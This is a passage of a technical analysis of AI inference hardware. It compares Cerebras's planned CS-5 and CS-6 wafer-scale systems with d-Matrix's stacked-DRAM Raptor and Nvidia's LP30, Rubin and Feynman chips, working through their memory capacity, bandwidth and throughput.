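Gear Live reports that Andrew Feldman, Cerebras's chief executive, expects four times the speed and 20 times the throughput by the end of 2027. If he is comparing with the CS-3, the CS-4 already provides twice the speed and 10 times the throughput, so the CS-5 would have to double both.

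Doubling the CS-4's 4,400 tokens per second on gpt-oss-120b gives 8,800, close to the target for smaller models. The target of 5,000 for large models is more ambitious. The CS-3 runs GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens per second and reached 981 on Kimi K2.6. Quadrupling those speeds gives 3,000 and about 3,900, so reaching the target would also take better software or shorter delays between wafers.

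The throughput target is even harder to reconcile with the memory capacity. Producing 3 million tokens per second per megawatt at 5,000 tokens per second per user requires 600 simultaneous users per megawatt. The 59-wafer layout for Kimi K3 draws about 2.6 megawatts, so it would have to serve about 1,560 users at once. With 44 gigabytes per wafer, it has room for 185 requests of 262,144 tokens, or at most about 950 requests even if they are very short. Serving each user more slowly would make the problem worse, because the same throughput would require more users.

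The CS-5 could get around this with more memory, lower power or help from other chips. The throughput target might also include input tokens, since Cerebras specifies "output" tokens in its speed targets but only "tokens" in this one. Coding agents read far more tokens than they write, so counting input would make 3 million much easier to reach.

### How much memory the CS-5 might have

Cerebras has not disclosed the CS-5's SRAM capacity. Wallstreetcn's *Cerebras电话会* (2026), a Chinese account of the company's results call on 12 November, reports that TSMC will make the new wafer on the same 5-nanometre process as the WSE-3T. If so, neither SRAM nor logic will shrink, and any extra memory will have to take space from cores. By the earlier estimate, even a newer process would have allowed only about 59 gigabytes.

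The CS-5 will therefore probably have about as much memory per wafer as the CS-4, unless Cerebras gives up cores. Doubling the clock again, to 5.6 gigahertz, would make the chip very hard to power and cool, so Cerebras has more likely achieved the CS-5's extra speed by redesigning the cores to read and calculate more in each clock cycle.

Little extra memory would make models of 50 trillion weights very expensive to serve. At 4 bits per weight, such a model takes up 25 terabytes:

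**25 TB ÷ 44 GB ≈ 570 wafers, or 190 racks**

At the CS-4's power, those racks would draw about 25 megawatts, even with no memory set aside for KV caches. At 2 microseconds per hop, a trip through 570 wafers would take at least 1.1 milliseconds, limiting the system to fewer than 900 passes per second. That may be why Cerebras promises only "interactive speeds" for these models.

Cerebras would also have to change how it divides the model. If a model this large had 93 layers, as Kimi K3 does, each layer would need more than six wafers. The links are too slow for those wafers to work in parallel. Cerebras could instead send each token through them in turn, with each wafer adding the results of its own experts, but it hasn't said whether it would.

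Support for 50 trillion weights isn't new with the CS-5, since Sacra's *Cerebras Systems* reports the same claim for the CS-4. Feldman also told analysts in November that rumours that Cerebras was technically unable to run OpenAI's Astra were false, and that its systems could handle models of that size and larger. Being able to run such a model doesn't mean being able to run it cheaply. Cerebras promises that the CS-6 will need a tenth as many wafers, which would cut 570 to 57, fewer than Kimi K3 needs today.

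### Sharing the work with AMD and Amazon

Until the CS-6 arrives, Cerebras's main way to make up for its wafers' small memory is to pair them with chips that use HBM. These include AMD's GPUs and Trainium, the AI chip from Amazon Web Services (AWS). Cerebras (2026) said in its second-quarter results that the AMD version would enter production in the fourth quarter of 2026. It expects the AWS version to reach Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, in the first quarter of 2027.

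Both versions run prefill on the HBM chips and decode on the wafers, as described earlier. A later AMD version will connect the wafers to Helios, AMD's rack of MI455X GPUs. *AMD Fires Back At NVIDIA's Groq Bet, Fuses The Cerebras Wafer-Scale Engine* (Saleem, 2026) reports a claim of five times as many tokens per second per watt.

A fivefold gain is possible only if prefill was taking up at least 80 percent of the wafers' time, so that removing it leaves five times as much time for decode. The share would have to be even higher to produce five times as many tokens per watt, because the GPUs use electricity too. Coding agents send very long inputs, so they could plausibly gain this much, but a chatbot that receives short questions would gain less.

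Moving prefill frees some SRAM because the wafers no longer hold caches for requests still in prefill. Caches for requests in decode stay on the wafers. To move those as well, Cerebras would have to use the more radical division described earlier, in which the HBM chips also calculate attention during decode. Each wafer could then hold two layers of Kimi K3, so the model would need 47 wafers instead of 59. The limit on simultaneous long requests would rise from 185 to about 950, and the fixed-size records that remain on the wafers would set this new limit.

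But HBM's bandwidth would then limit the speed. The growing caches of 185 requests at 262,144 tokens add up to 670 gigabytes, which would fit in three GPUs with 288 gigabytes each. If every user is to get 1,000 tokens per second, the GPUs have to read all of it 1,000 times per second:

**670 GB × 1,000 per second = 670 TB/s**

This would take roughly 40 to 170 GPUs at the 4 to 18 terabytes per second that Davies and colleagues modelled for HBM. Dividing the work this way therefore suits shorter conversations or slower services. The CS-6 could avoid the problem if its DRAM has far more bandwidth than HBM.

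Pairing two kinds of machine also has a commercial drawback. Xie and colleagues point out that customers fix the ratio of prefill to decode hardware when they place the order and keep it for five years or more, while the workload changes. Reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before answering, increased the amount of decode. Coding agents then reduced the computation needed for prefill, because much of their input repeats text whose cache the system has already stored.

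Suppose an operator spends half its budget on GPUs for prefill and half on wafers for decode. If the prefill work per request later falls by half, half of the GPUs, or a quarter of the investment, will sit idle. An operator with only GPUs could reassign them to decode. Buying too many GPUs is still safer than buying too many wafers, because spare GPUs can run decode for customers who accept lower speeds, while spare wafers are poorly suited to prefill.

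The CS-6 would reduce this risk by putting more memory in the same machine as the cores. But the wafer would still be short of compute, which is the reason for moving prefill to GPUs.

### Where the three systems stood in November

Sacra says CS-4 shipments began in the third quarter of 2026, but the Chinese newspaper Securities Times reported on 13 November, in *发布利好，英伟达竞争对手，盘后暴涨超18%* (2026), that volume production was about to begin. Both can be right if Cerebras delivered a few early units.

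The third-quarter results fit a slow start. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cerebras Systems CBRS Q3 2026* (2026) reports that hardware revenue fell to $68.9 million from $96.8 million a year earlier. But this is only weak evidence about the CS-4, because Cerebras also installs machines in its own data centres. Those machines generate cloud revenue, which rose to $141.9 million, more than three and a half times the year-earlier figure.

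The CS-5 is further along than Cerebras disclosed at Hot Chips. Feldman said on the November call that the company had sent the finished WSE-5 design for manufacture on 15 June, ten weeks before the conference. The first chips have since come back and are running models in tests inside their chassis, which he described as ahead of schedule. Working chips make a 2027 launch much more credible, but Cerebras hasn't published any speed measurements.

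Wallstreetcn's summary of the call has no news of the CS-6.

### How earlier promises turned out

Cerebras has usually delivered the hardware it announced, but its headline figures don't apply equally to all workloads. When it launched the WSE-3 in March 2024, it promised twice the performance of the WSE-2 for the same power and price. The advertised arithmetic speed did double, but SRAM bandwidth rose by only 5 percent and capacity by 10 percent, so decode, which depends heavily on memory, had much less to gain.

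The CS-4's doubling is more useful because the faster clock speeds up both memory and arithmetic. The claim that it is up to 30 times as fast as GPUs rests on one model, gpt-oss-120b, and on GPU systems that Cerebras didn't name, according to The Next Web's *Cerebras launches the CS-4, its first multi-wafer system*. Irrational Analysis (2026), an investor's newsletter that was otherwise fairly positive about the launch, complained in *Cerebras Supernova 2026* that one performance slide left out the number of wafers. The same omission would make performance claims about the CS-6 impossible to judge, since its main selling point is that it needs fewer wafers.

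The AMD pairing has arrived on schedule, but Cerebras is late in supplying computing capacity to OpenAI. Either side can cancel any portion of that capacity that is at least 90 days late, and Cerebras estimates that less than 5 percent of the total is at risk this year. It expects to catch up in the second half of 2027. Feldman blames unfinished buildings and missing power connections, and says Cerebras has the systems and materials ready. If he is right, the delay is little evidence of engineering problems, but a lack of finished data centres could also delay the CS-5 and CS-6.

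Futurum's *Cerebras CS-4 Makes the Rack the New Chip* reports that Cerebras told investors it would expand manufacturing capacity more than tenfold during 2026. In November, Feldman still expected to reach that target by the end of the year.

### When the CS-6 could arrive

The CS-6 is two generations after the CS-4. A 2028 date for it is an inference from the one-year gap between the CS-4 and CS-5. Cerebras says Nexus gives it a path to doubling token speed every year for the next several years, but that does not confirm the date. Cerebras could double the speed for a year without the CS-6, as it did in 2026 without a new wafer design.

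Cerebras has introduced a new wafer every two or three years, in 2019, 2021 and 2024, and the next is due in 2027. Another gap of that length would put the CS-6 in 2029 or 2030. It could come sooner because Cerebras has been working on it since 2024, in parallel with the CS-5.

Cerebras is allowing about a year between sending the WSE-5 design for manufacture and starting production. On a similar schedule, it would have to finish the CS-6's processor design by the end of 2027 to begin production by the end of 2028. It would probably need to finish the design earlier, because it also has to bond the DRAM and test the complete stack.

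A 2028 launch would also mean buying DRAM when Feldman expects memory to still be scarce and expensive. He presents Cerebras's independence from HBM as an advantage over its competitors, but the CS-6's need for DRAM would weaken that advantage.

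## How other inference-chip makers are stacking memory

Cerebras built its business on SRAM and now plans to add DRAM for capacity. The Californian start-up d-Matrix, which also makes SRAM-based inference chips, presented a stacked-DRAM chip called Raptor at the same Hot Chips conference. Nvidia reportedly plans stacked DRAM for a chip based on the designs of Groq, another start-up that uses SRAM. Nvidia's GPUs will continue to use HBM, and Amazon is working with Nvidia on a custom version of it.

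d-Matrix has disclosed far more about Raptor than Cerebras has about the CS-6, so Raptor is the best available guide to what stacked DRAM could offer a wafer-scale chip.

### How Raptor is built

Corsair, d-Matrix's current product, is a card with 2 gigabytes of SRAM. A pair of cards reads its SRAM at about 300 terabytes per second, according to ServeTheHome's *d-Matrix Raptor 3D-DRAM Accelerator for Generative Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). A Raptor card will have 32 gigabytes of DRAM, 16 times the capacity of a Corsair card's SRAM. It will read that DRAM at about 100 terabytes per second, about two thirds the bandwidth of one Corsair card.

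A rack of 72 cards would hold 2.3 terabytes and read it at 7,200 terabytes per second. ServerNews' *d-Matrix присоединилась к альянсу NVLink Fusion* (2026), citing The Register, reports that a version for Nvidia's racks will use up to 144 smaller modules, each with 16 gigabytes of memory and about 50 terabytes per second of bandwidth, so a full rack would have the same totals.

Raptor joins two chips face to face. The upper chip holds the logic and some SRAM, and the lower one is DRAM. TSMC will make the upper chip on a 4-nanometre process. d-Matrix gives a figure of 36 micrometres for the stacking process, which is within the usual range for solder-bump spacing and 12 times the figure for the hybrid bonding described earlier. The company calls the process proven, cheap and high-yield.

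If the solder connections are 36 micrometres apart, a square grid has room for about 770 per square millimetre. That is enough to give stacked DRAM very high bandwidth without hybrid bonding, because the DRAM is divided into hundreds of small sections, called banks, that can all deliver data at once. Each DRAM chip uses 768 banks. With 256 data lines per bank, the chip would have about 197,000 lines, compared with 2,048 for a stack of HBM4, and they would take up roughly 255 square millimetres of its surface. Solder also tolerates more dust than hybrid bonding, which could make it attractive to Cerebras, although d-Matrix will use it on much smaller pieces than a whole wafer.

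Sources disagree about how many DRAM layers d-Matrix's chip has. *d-Matrix Claims 20x Bandwidth Density Over NVIDIA Rubin In New Chip* (Killian, 2026) gives up to four, but d-Matrix's slides describe the 32-gigabyte version as having only one. Both can be right if the company plans versions with more layers later.

Each connected layer of memory adds bandwidth, but every layer also makes the chip harder to cool, and connecting it takes power and area away from the cores. In *DeepStack*, simulated chips decoding only four requests at a time did best with about nine layers because of the added bandwidth. Decoding large batches caused the most heat problems, pushing many of the simulated designs above 85 °C.

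### Getting the full bandwidth out of the DRAM

Raptor's designers had to solve a mismatch between how much data a memory channel delivers at once and how much the arithmetic units take. The 768 banks form 256 channels of three banks each. A bank delivers 32 bytes at a time, so a channel delivers 96, but the arithmetic units take data in blocks of 128. Fetching one block would take two reads, or 192 bytes, and waste 64 of them. That would waste about 33 of a card's 100 terabytes per second of peak bandwidth.

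d-Matrix's solution is to fetch three blocks together. Four reads of 96 bytes bring in 384 bytes, exactly three blocks, so nothing goes to waste.

*Exploring the Efficiency of 3D-Stacked AI Chip Architecture for LLM Inference* (2026) identifies a more general problem with stacking. Each core has its own connections to the DRAM directly above or below it, so most connections are idle if the data the model needs is concentrated in a few places, as Kimi K3's experts could be on a CS-6. HBM has limited bandwidth, but it can usually keep its connections busy because many banks share each one.

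Faulty banks are another problem. If 1 percent of banks were faulty, only about one in 4,600 of Raptor's DRAM chips would have all 840 banks working. Throwing away the rest after bonding would also waste the good logic bonded to them. d-Matrix therefore keeps 72 banks as spares and adds switches that let a channel skip a faulty bank and use the next one. This leaves every channel with three working banks, which is important because a single slow channel can hold up the rest of the chip.

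The spares make up nearly 9 percent of the banks, similar to the 7 percent of cores that Cerebras holds in reserve on its wafers. Spare banks could help Cerebras with scattered faults in the DRAM but would be less useful against the unbonded patches described earlier.

### What d-Matrix has measured and what it has projected

d-Matrix's silicon measurements come from Pavehawk, a test chip that reached its laboratory in August 2025. *Going Vertical* (2026), a d-Matrix post, reports that engineers ran Pavehawk at different voltages and temperatures and measured about 0.4 picojoules per bit moved in the worst cases. The post also gives a bandwidth of 20 terabytes per second per stack and calls this ten times HBM4's, but presents the tenfold improvement as a target. SemiAnalysis reports that Samsung has demonstrated an HBM4 stack running at 3.3 terabytes per second, which would reduce the advantage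 to about six times.

All of Raptor's figures are projections, because the chip had not been built when d-Matrix presented it. In that presentation, d-Matrix compared Raptor favourably with Nvidia's Rubin, the GPU generation after Blackwell, on bandwidth and energy. In September, d-Matrix (2026) said it expected to send the design for manufacture before the end of the year and to have the first Raptor systems in Nvidia's racks in the fourth quarter of 2027. In November, Knight quoted an engineer at the company who still expected the chip in 2027.

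d-Matrix claims a bandwidth of 32.6 gigabytes per second per square millimetre of silicon, against roughly 1.5 for Rubin, and rounds the ratio to 20. The difference per package is much smaller. Wccftech gives a total bandwidth of 1.6 petabytes per second for a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs, or about 22 terabytes per second each, so a Raptor card would have about 4.5 times the bandwidth of one GPU.

Most of the gap between 20 and 4.5 comes from the choice of which silicon area to count. At 1.5 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, a Rubin package would need nearly 15,000 square millimetres of silicon to reach 22 terabytes per second. That is many times the area of its GPU chips, so d-Matrix appears to be counting every layer of every HBM stack separately. Those layers mainly add capacity, and Rubin has nine times as much memory as a Raptor card. The claim is therefore a fair comparison of how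 much silicon each design needs for its bandwidth, but it doesn't mean a Raptor card is 20 times as fast.

The energy comparison also depends on what d-Matrix includes. It gives 2.96 milliwatts per gigabyte per second for Raptor and 40 for HBM, a ratio of 13.5. These figures equal 0.37 and 5 picojoules per bit. But 5 picojoules is the upper end of d-Matrix's range for HBM systems and includes energy used elsewhere on the chip. In another part of the talk, the company used 2.4 picojoules for HBM:

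**HBM: 100 TB/s × 8 bits × 2.4 pJ ≈ 1,920 W**

**Raptor: 100 TB/s × 8 bits × 0.37 pJ ≈ 296 W**

By this comparison, Raptor uses 6.5 times less energy. That is still a large saving, and the Pavehawk measurement makes it believable. d-Matrix also plans to invert some blocks of data before sending them, so that fewer wires switch between 0 and 1. It calculates that this would save another 20 percent.

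### Raptor's projected speed on Kimi K3

Killian reports projected speeds of 2,121 tokens per second per user on GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and 785 on Kimi K3, both with 32 simultaneous users. ServeTheHome reports roughly 1,000 tokens per second per user for a model with about 3 trillion weights and a million-token context. ServeTheHome's figure may be for fewer users or different settings.

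Kimi K3's 1.5 terabytes of weights would fit in one rack and leave 0.8 terabytes for caches. d-Matrix estimates that the caches of 64 users with a million tokens each take up about 935 gigabytes, and Kimi K3 would need almost exactly that much. That is slightly too much for one rack, which could hold the caches of about 55 such users. By comparison, 59 of Cerebras's present wafers, which fill 20 racks, can hold 46 requests of that length.

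Raptor's bandwidth is high enough for the claimed speed, but how much of it a user gets depends on the way d-Matrix divides the model. Suppose each card holds its own layers, as Cerebras's wafers do. A token then reads from only one card at a time, and with a million tokens of context it needs 52 gigabytes of weights and nearly 15 gigabytes of cache:

**67 GB ÷ 100 TB/s ≈ 0.67 milliseconds, or at most 1,500 tokens per second**

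If all 72 cards work on every layer together, they can share the reading. The 32 users would need about 390 different experts per layer, assuming the router picks them independently. Including the caches and the weights that every token uses, the cards would read about 1.13 terabytes for each step:

**1.13 TB ÷ 7,200 TB/s ≈ 0.16 milliseconds, or at most 6,400 tokens per second for each user**

In return, the cards would have to exchange results in every layer. At 785 tokens per second, each token takes 1.27 milliseconds, so most of that time would go to communication, arithmetic and waiting.

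Both limits are well above 785 and 1,000, so the projections are physically plausible. But stacked DRAM may not be the only way to reach such speeds. A Rubin rack with 1.6 petabytes per second of memory bandwidth could read the same 1.13 terabytes in about 0.7 milliseconds, which would in theory allow 1,400 tokens per second. Real GPU systems usually fall far short of their bandwidth limits. Raptor's designers expect to lose less time, but nobody can check that until d-Matrix has working chips.

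### Nvidia's Groq chips

Groq also built its chips around SRAM. Nvidia paid $20 billion in December 2025 to license Groq's technology and hire most of its staff. Tom's Hardware reports that the first chip from the deal, the LP30, has roughly 500 megabytes of SRAM and no HBM, and that Nvidia said in August the chip was already in production.

A rack of 256 LP30s has 128 gigabytes of SRAM and 40 petabytes per second of bandwidth. A CS-4 rack has 132 gigabytes of SRAM on only three wafers, with more than three times the bandwidth. Neither rack can hold the weights of a large model. Kimi K3's weights alone would fill 12 racks of LP30s, or about 3,000 chips.

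Nvidia's published speed test used a much smaller model. Artificial Analysis measured 3,431 tokens per second on Gemma 4 31B with a context of 100,000 tokens, about four times as fast as the fastest public service. But the system was private and handled one request at a time, while the public services were shared among customers. The model has 31 billion weights and fits in a single rack, so the test doesn't show how the chips would perform on a model with trillions.

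For large models, Nvidia plans to combine LP30s with GPUs. The GPUs would hold the KV caches and calculate attention, while the LP30s would run the experts (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2026, *Nvidia*). The same division of work could free Cerebras's wafers from holding caches. In each layer, the results have to go from the GPUs to the LP30s and back. To hide the delay, the system splits requests into groups, so one group can use the GPUs while another uses the LP30s.

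Nvidia's next version, the LP35, will mainly add support for a 4-bit number format. The LP40, which TSMC will make on a 3-nanometre process, will be a larger change. Patel and colleagues report that Nvidia plans to give it hybrid-bonded DRAM from the Korean memory maker SK Hynix, with bandwidth and latency only slightly worse than SRAM's.

Nvidia has not confirmed in its public roadmap that the LP40 will use stacked DRAM. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia updates data center roadmap with Rosa CPU and stacked Feynman GPUs* (2026), the roadmap places the LP40 in 2028 and lists the 4-bit format and NVLink, Nvidia's system for connecting chips, but not stacked memory of either type. The report of stacked DRAM comes from an analysis firm, whereas Cerebras and d-Matrix have announced their plans publicly.

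The claim that bandwidth would drop only slightly also looks optimistic. An LP30 reads its SRAM at about 156 terabytes per second and is close to the largest size a lithography machine can print. A single layer of DRAM with Raptor's bandwidth per square millimetre would deliver about 28 terabytes per second over that area. If d-Matrix's area figure includes both the logic and the DRAM beneath it, the result would be 56 terabytes per second, about a third of the SRAM's bandwidth. The LP40 could do better because hybrid bonding allows more connections than solder, but its DRAM would have to supply data much faster than Raptor's to come close to the SRAM's bandwidth. Capacity would rise from half a gigabyte to between 9 and 18 gigabytes.

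SK Hynix is the leading maker of HBM. If it is also preparing custom DRAM for Nvidia, Cerebras might have to compete with a much larger customer for SK Hynix's engineers and production lines. PieceMakers, the smaller supplier, is less established, and Downing reports that it still relies on design fees.

### Why GPUs still use HBM

A Rubin GPU has 288 gigabytes of HBM4. Samsung has demonstrated a stack that holds 36 gigabytes in 12 layers of DRAM, so eight such stacks would provide that capacity. Each of the stack's 2,048 data lines runs at about 13 gigabits per second, nearly 50 times the speed of the lines in the SeDRAM device described earlier.

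A Rubin GPU reads its memory at about 22 terabytes per second, so reading all of it once takes 13 milliseconds. A Raptor card would take 0.32 milliseconds, partly because it has much less memory. The table compares full racks, using d-Matrix's projections for Raptor.

| | 72 Rubin GPUs | 72 Raptor cards |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 20.7 TB | 2.3 TB |
| Bandwidth | 1,600 TB/s | 7,200 TB/s |
| Room for caches beside Kimi K3 | About 19 TB | About 0.8 TB |

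The Rubin rack suits a service with many users or very long conversations, since it has more than 20 times the space for caches. Raptor is for customers who will pay more for speed, which is also Cerebras's market.

Adding HBM bandwidth is difficult because the processor's edge, which Ma and Patterson call the shoreline, has limited room. Doubling a chip's width and height gives it four times the area for cores but only twice the shoreline, so bandwidth per core falls by half. The WSE would be an extreme case, with 54 times the area of the largest ordinary chip but only about seven times the edge. Its 84 identical fields would be a further problem.

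A GPU maker can put several processors and more HBM stacks in one package, but the package then becomes larger and harder to build. d-Matrix estimates that present packages fit 8 to 16 stacks and have a practical bandwidth limit of around 20 terabytes per second. Nvidia had planned to put four compute chips and 1 terabyte of HBM4E, a faster version of HBM4, in each package of Rubin Ultra, due in 2027. It has reportedly dropped that layout because of manufacturing concerns (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia reportedly cancels quad-die Rubin Ultra GPU in favor of dual-GPU design*). If so, the 1-terabyte figure may no longer apply.

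Nvidia is also trying to get more bandwidth from the same chip edge with a custom memory called NVHBM. Nvidia says it offers up to 30 percent more bandwidth per stack than standard HBM4E and uses 15 percent less power. It also reduces the area of the interface circuits by up to 67 percent, which leaves more space for cores. According to Nvidia, Amazon's chip-design unit, Annapurna Labs, will be the first company to work with it on using the memory. These gains are useful and require little change in how the chips are built, but the increase in bandwidth is much smaller than d-Matrix expects from its own approach.

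Nvidia's Feynman GPUs, planned for 2028, will stack logic on logic. heise online's *Nvidia Feynman comes with stacked GPU dies and custom HBM* (2026) reports that Nvidia will put GPU chips on top of one another, and Tom's Hardware reports that the memory will be a custom form of HBM. Nvidia hasn't announced Feynman's memory capacity or bandwidth, and nothing in its roadmap indicates that DRAM will sit directly on the GPU, as it will on the CS-6's wafer.

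Ma and Patterson describe an intermediate option in which a designer would add computing circuits to the base chip that manages the memory in every HBM stack. This would reuse existing HBM designs, but a custom stack like Raptor's can have a wider connection and therefore more bandwidth for the same power.

### Small pieces and whole wafers

Each Raptor card must have several small stacks. Based on d-Matrix's bandwidth figure, a card needs about 3,070 square millimetres of silicon, or a footprint of roughly 1,530 square millimetres if that total counts both layers. Even the smaller area is more than a lithography machine can print as one chip.

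If one stack fails, d-Matrix loses only two chips of at most 858 square millimetres each. A serious failure at Cerebras could ruin two whole wafers if the company bonds a DRAM wafer to the WSE, as its earlier concept suggests.

Because d-Matrix cuts its silicon into pieces, a Raptor rack also needs links between the stacks on a card and between 72 cards. When several cards share a layer of a model, they have to exchange results over the links between them many times for each token. On a CS-6, cores working on the same layer could use the wafer's own wiring.

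Raptor's density also gives a second estimate of what a wafer could hold, independent of the older devices used earlier. If the WSE had one layer of similar DRAM, its capacity and bandwidth would be about 15 times those of a Raptor card:

**capacity: 46,225 mm² ÷ 3,070 mm² × 32 GB ≈ 480 GB**

**bandwidth: 46,225 mm² × 32.6 GB/s per mm² ≈ 1,500 TB/s**

Both estimates would double if d-Matrix's area includes the logic as well as the DRAM. Even the lower estimates exceed the 375 gigabytes and 745 terabytes per second that each of six wafers would need to serve 186 long Kimi K3 requests at 1,000 tokens per second each. Moving 1,500 terabytes per second would take about 4.5 kilowatts at Raptor's energy per bit, or a tenth of a CS-4 wafer's power. So if d-Matrix can build what it has described, one layer of DRAM should provide enough capacity and bandwidth for the CS-6.

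### Logic above the DRAM or below it

Raptor has its logic on top, where it is easier to cool but has to get its power through the DRAM. Killian compares this with AMD's Ryzen 9000 desktop processors, in which AMD moved a stacked SRAM chip from above the cores to below them to improve cooling.

The research design in *Exploring the Efficiency of 3D-Stacked AI Chip Architecture for LLM Inference* puts several layers of DRAM above the cores, which reverses both the order and the trade-off. d-Matrix's own accounts are inconsistent. In March, it wrote about adding DRAM on top of the compute, while Knight reports that Pavehawk tested DRAM underneath. Ma and Patterson list the stacking order as an open research question.

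Even with the logic on top, d-Matrix limits its power. It says liquid cooling can keep a single layer of DRAM below 100 °C if the stack produces no more than 0.5 watts per square millimetre. Over the area of the WSE, that would be:

**46,225 mm² × 0.5 W/mm² ≈ 23 kW**

A CS-4 wafer uses nearly twice as much, and even a CS-3 wafer uses slightly more. The limit doesn't apply directly to Cerebras, which has its own cooling system and uses unusually cold water. But it shows how hard it would be to add DRAM to the CS-6 while also increasing its computing power. Ma and Patterson suggest running the logic of a stacked chip at a low clock speed and voltage, since decode needs little arithmetic per byte. Cerebras did the opposite with the WSE-3T, doubling its clock speed.

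d-Matrix is more optimistic about the effect of heat on the DRAM itself. It designed Raptor for 105 °C, at which its memory needs refreshing every 4 milliseconds, compared with 32 milliseconds at 85 °C. By the general rule used earlier, refresh at 105 °C could block a DRAM channel more than a third of the time. d-Matrix calculates a loss of under 1.4 percent, because its design has to read 16 to 32 times fewer rows of memory cells. It also adds two kinds of error correction, since hotter memory makes more mistakes. If these methods work in finished chips, Cerebras may be able to let the CS-6's DRAM run hotter than 85 °C without losing much bandwidth.

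### The designs side by side

The table includes Rubin and the LP30, which have no DRAM stacked on their logic, to show what the stacked designs compete with. A Raptor chip can't be larger than one lithography field.

| Maker and product | What is stacked on what | Capacity | Bandwidth | Size of the bonded piece | Status and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebras CS-6 | DRAM and a wafer-scale chip, order undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed; 46,225 mm² if the chip keeps its size | In development, no date |
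| d-Matrix Raptor | Logic on DRAM | 32 GB per card | 100 TB/s per card | Undisclosed; at most 858 mm² | Projected figures; Nvidia-based racks due in late 2027 |
| Nvidia LP40 | DRAM and logic, according to SemiAnalysis; order undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Planned for 2028 |
| Nvidia Feynman | GPU chips on GPU chips, with custom HBM | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Planned for 2028 |
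| Nvidia Rubin | No memory on the logic; HBM4 beside it | 288 GB per GPU | 22 TB/s per GPU | None | 2026 |
| Nvidia LP30 | Nothing; SRAM inside the chip | 0.5 GB per chip | 156 TB/s per chip | None | In production |
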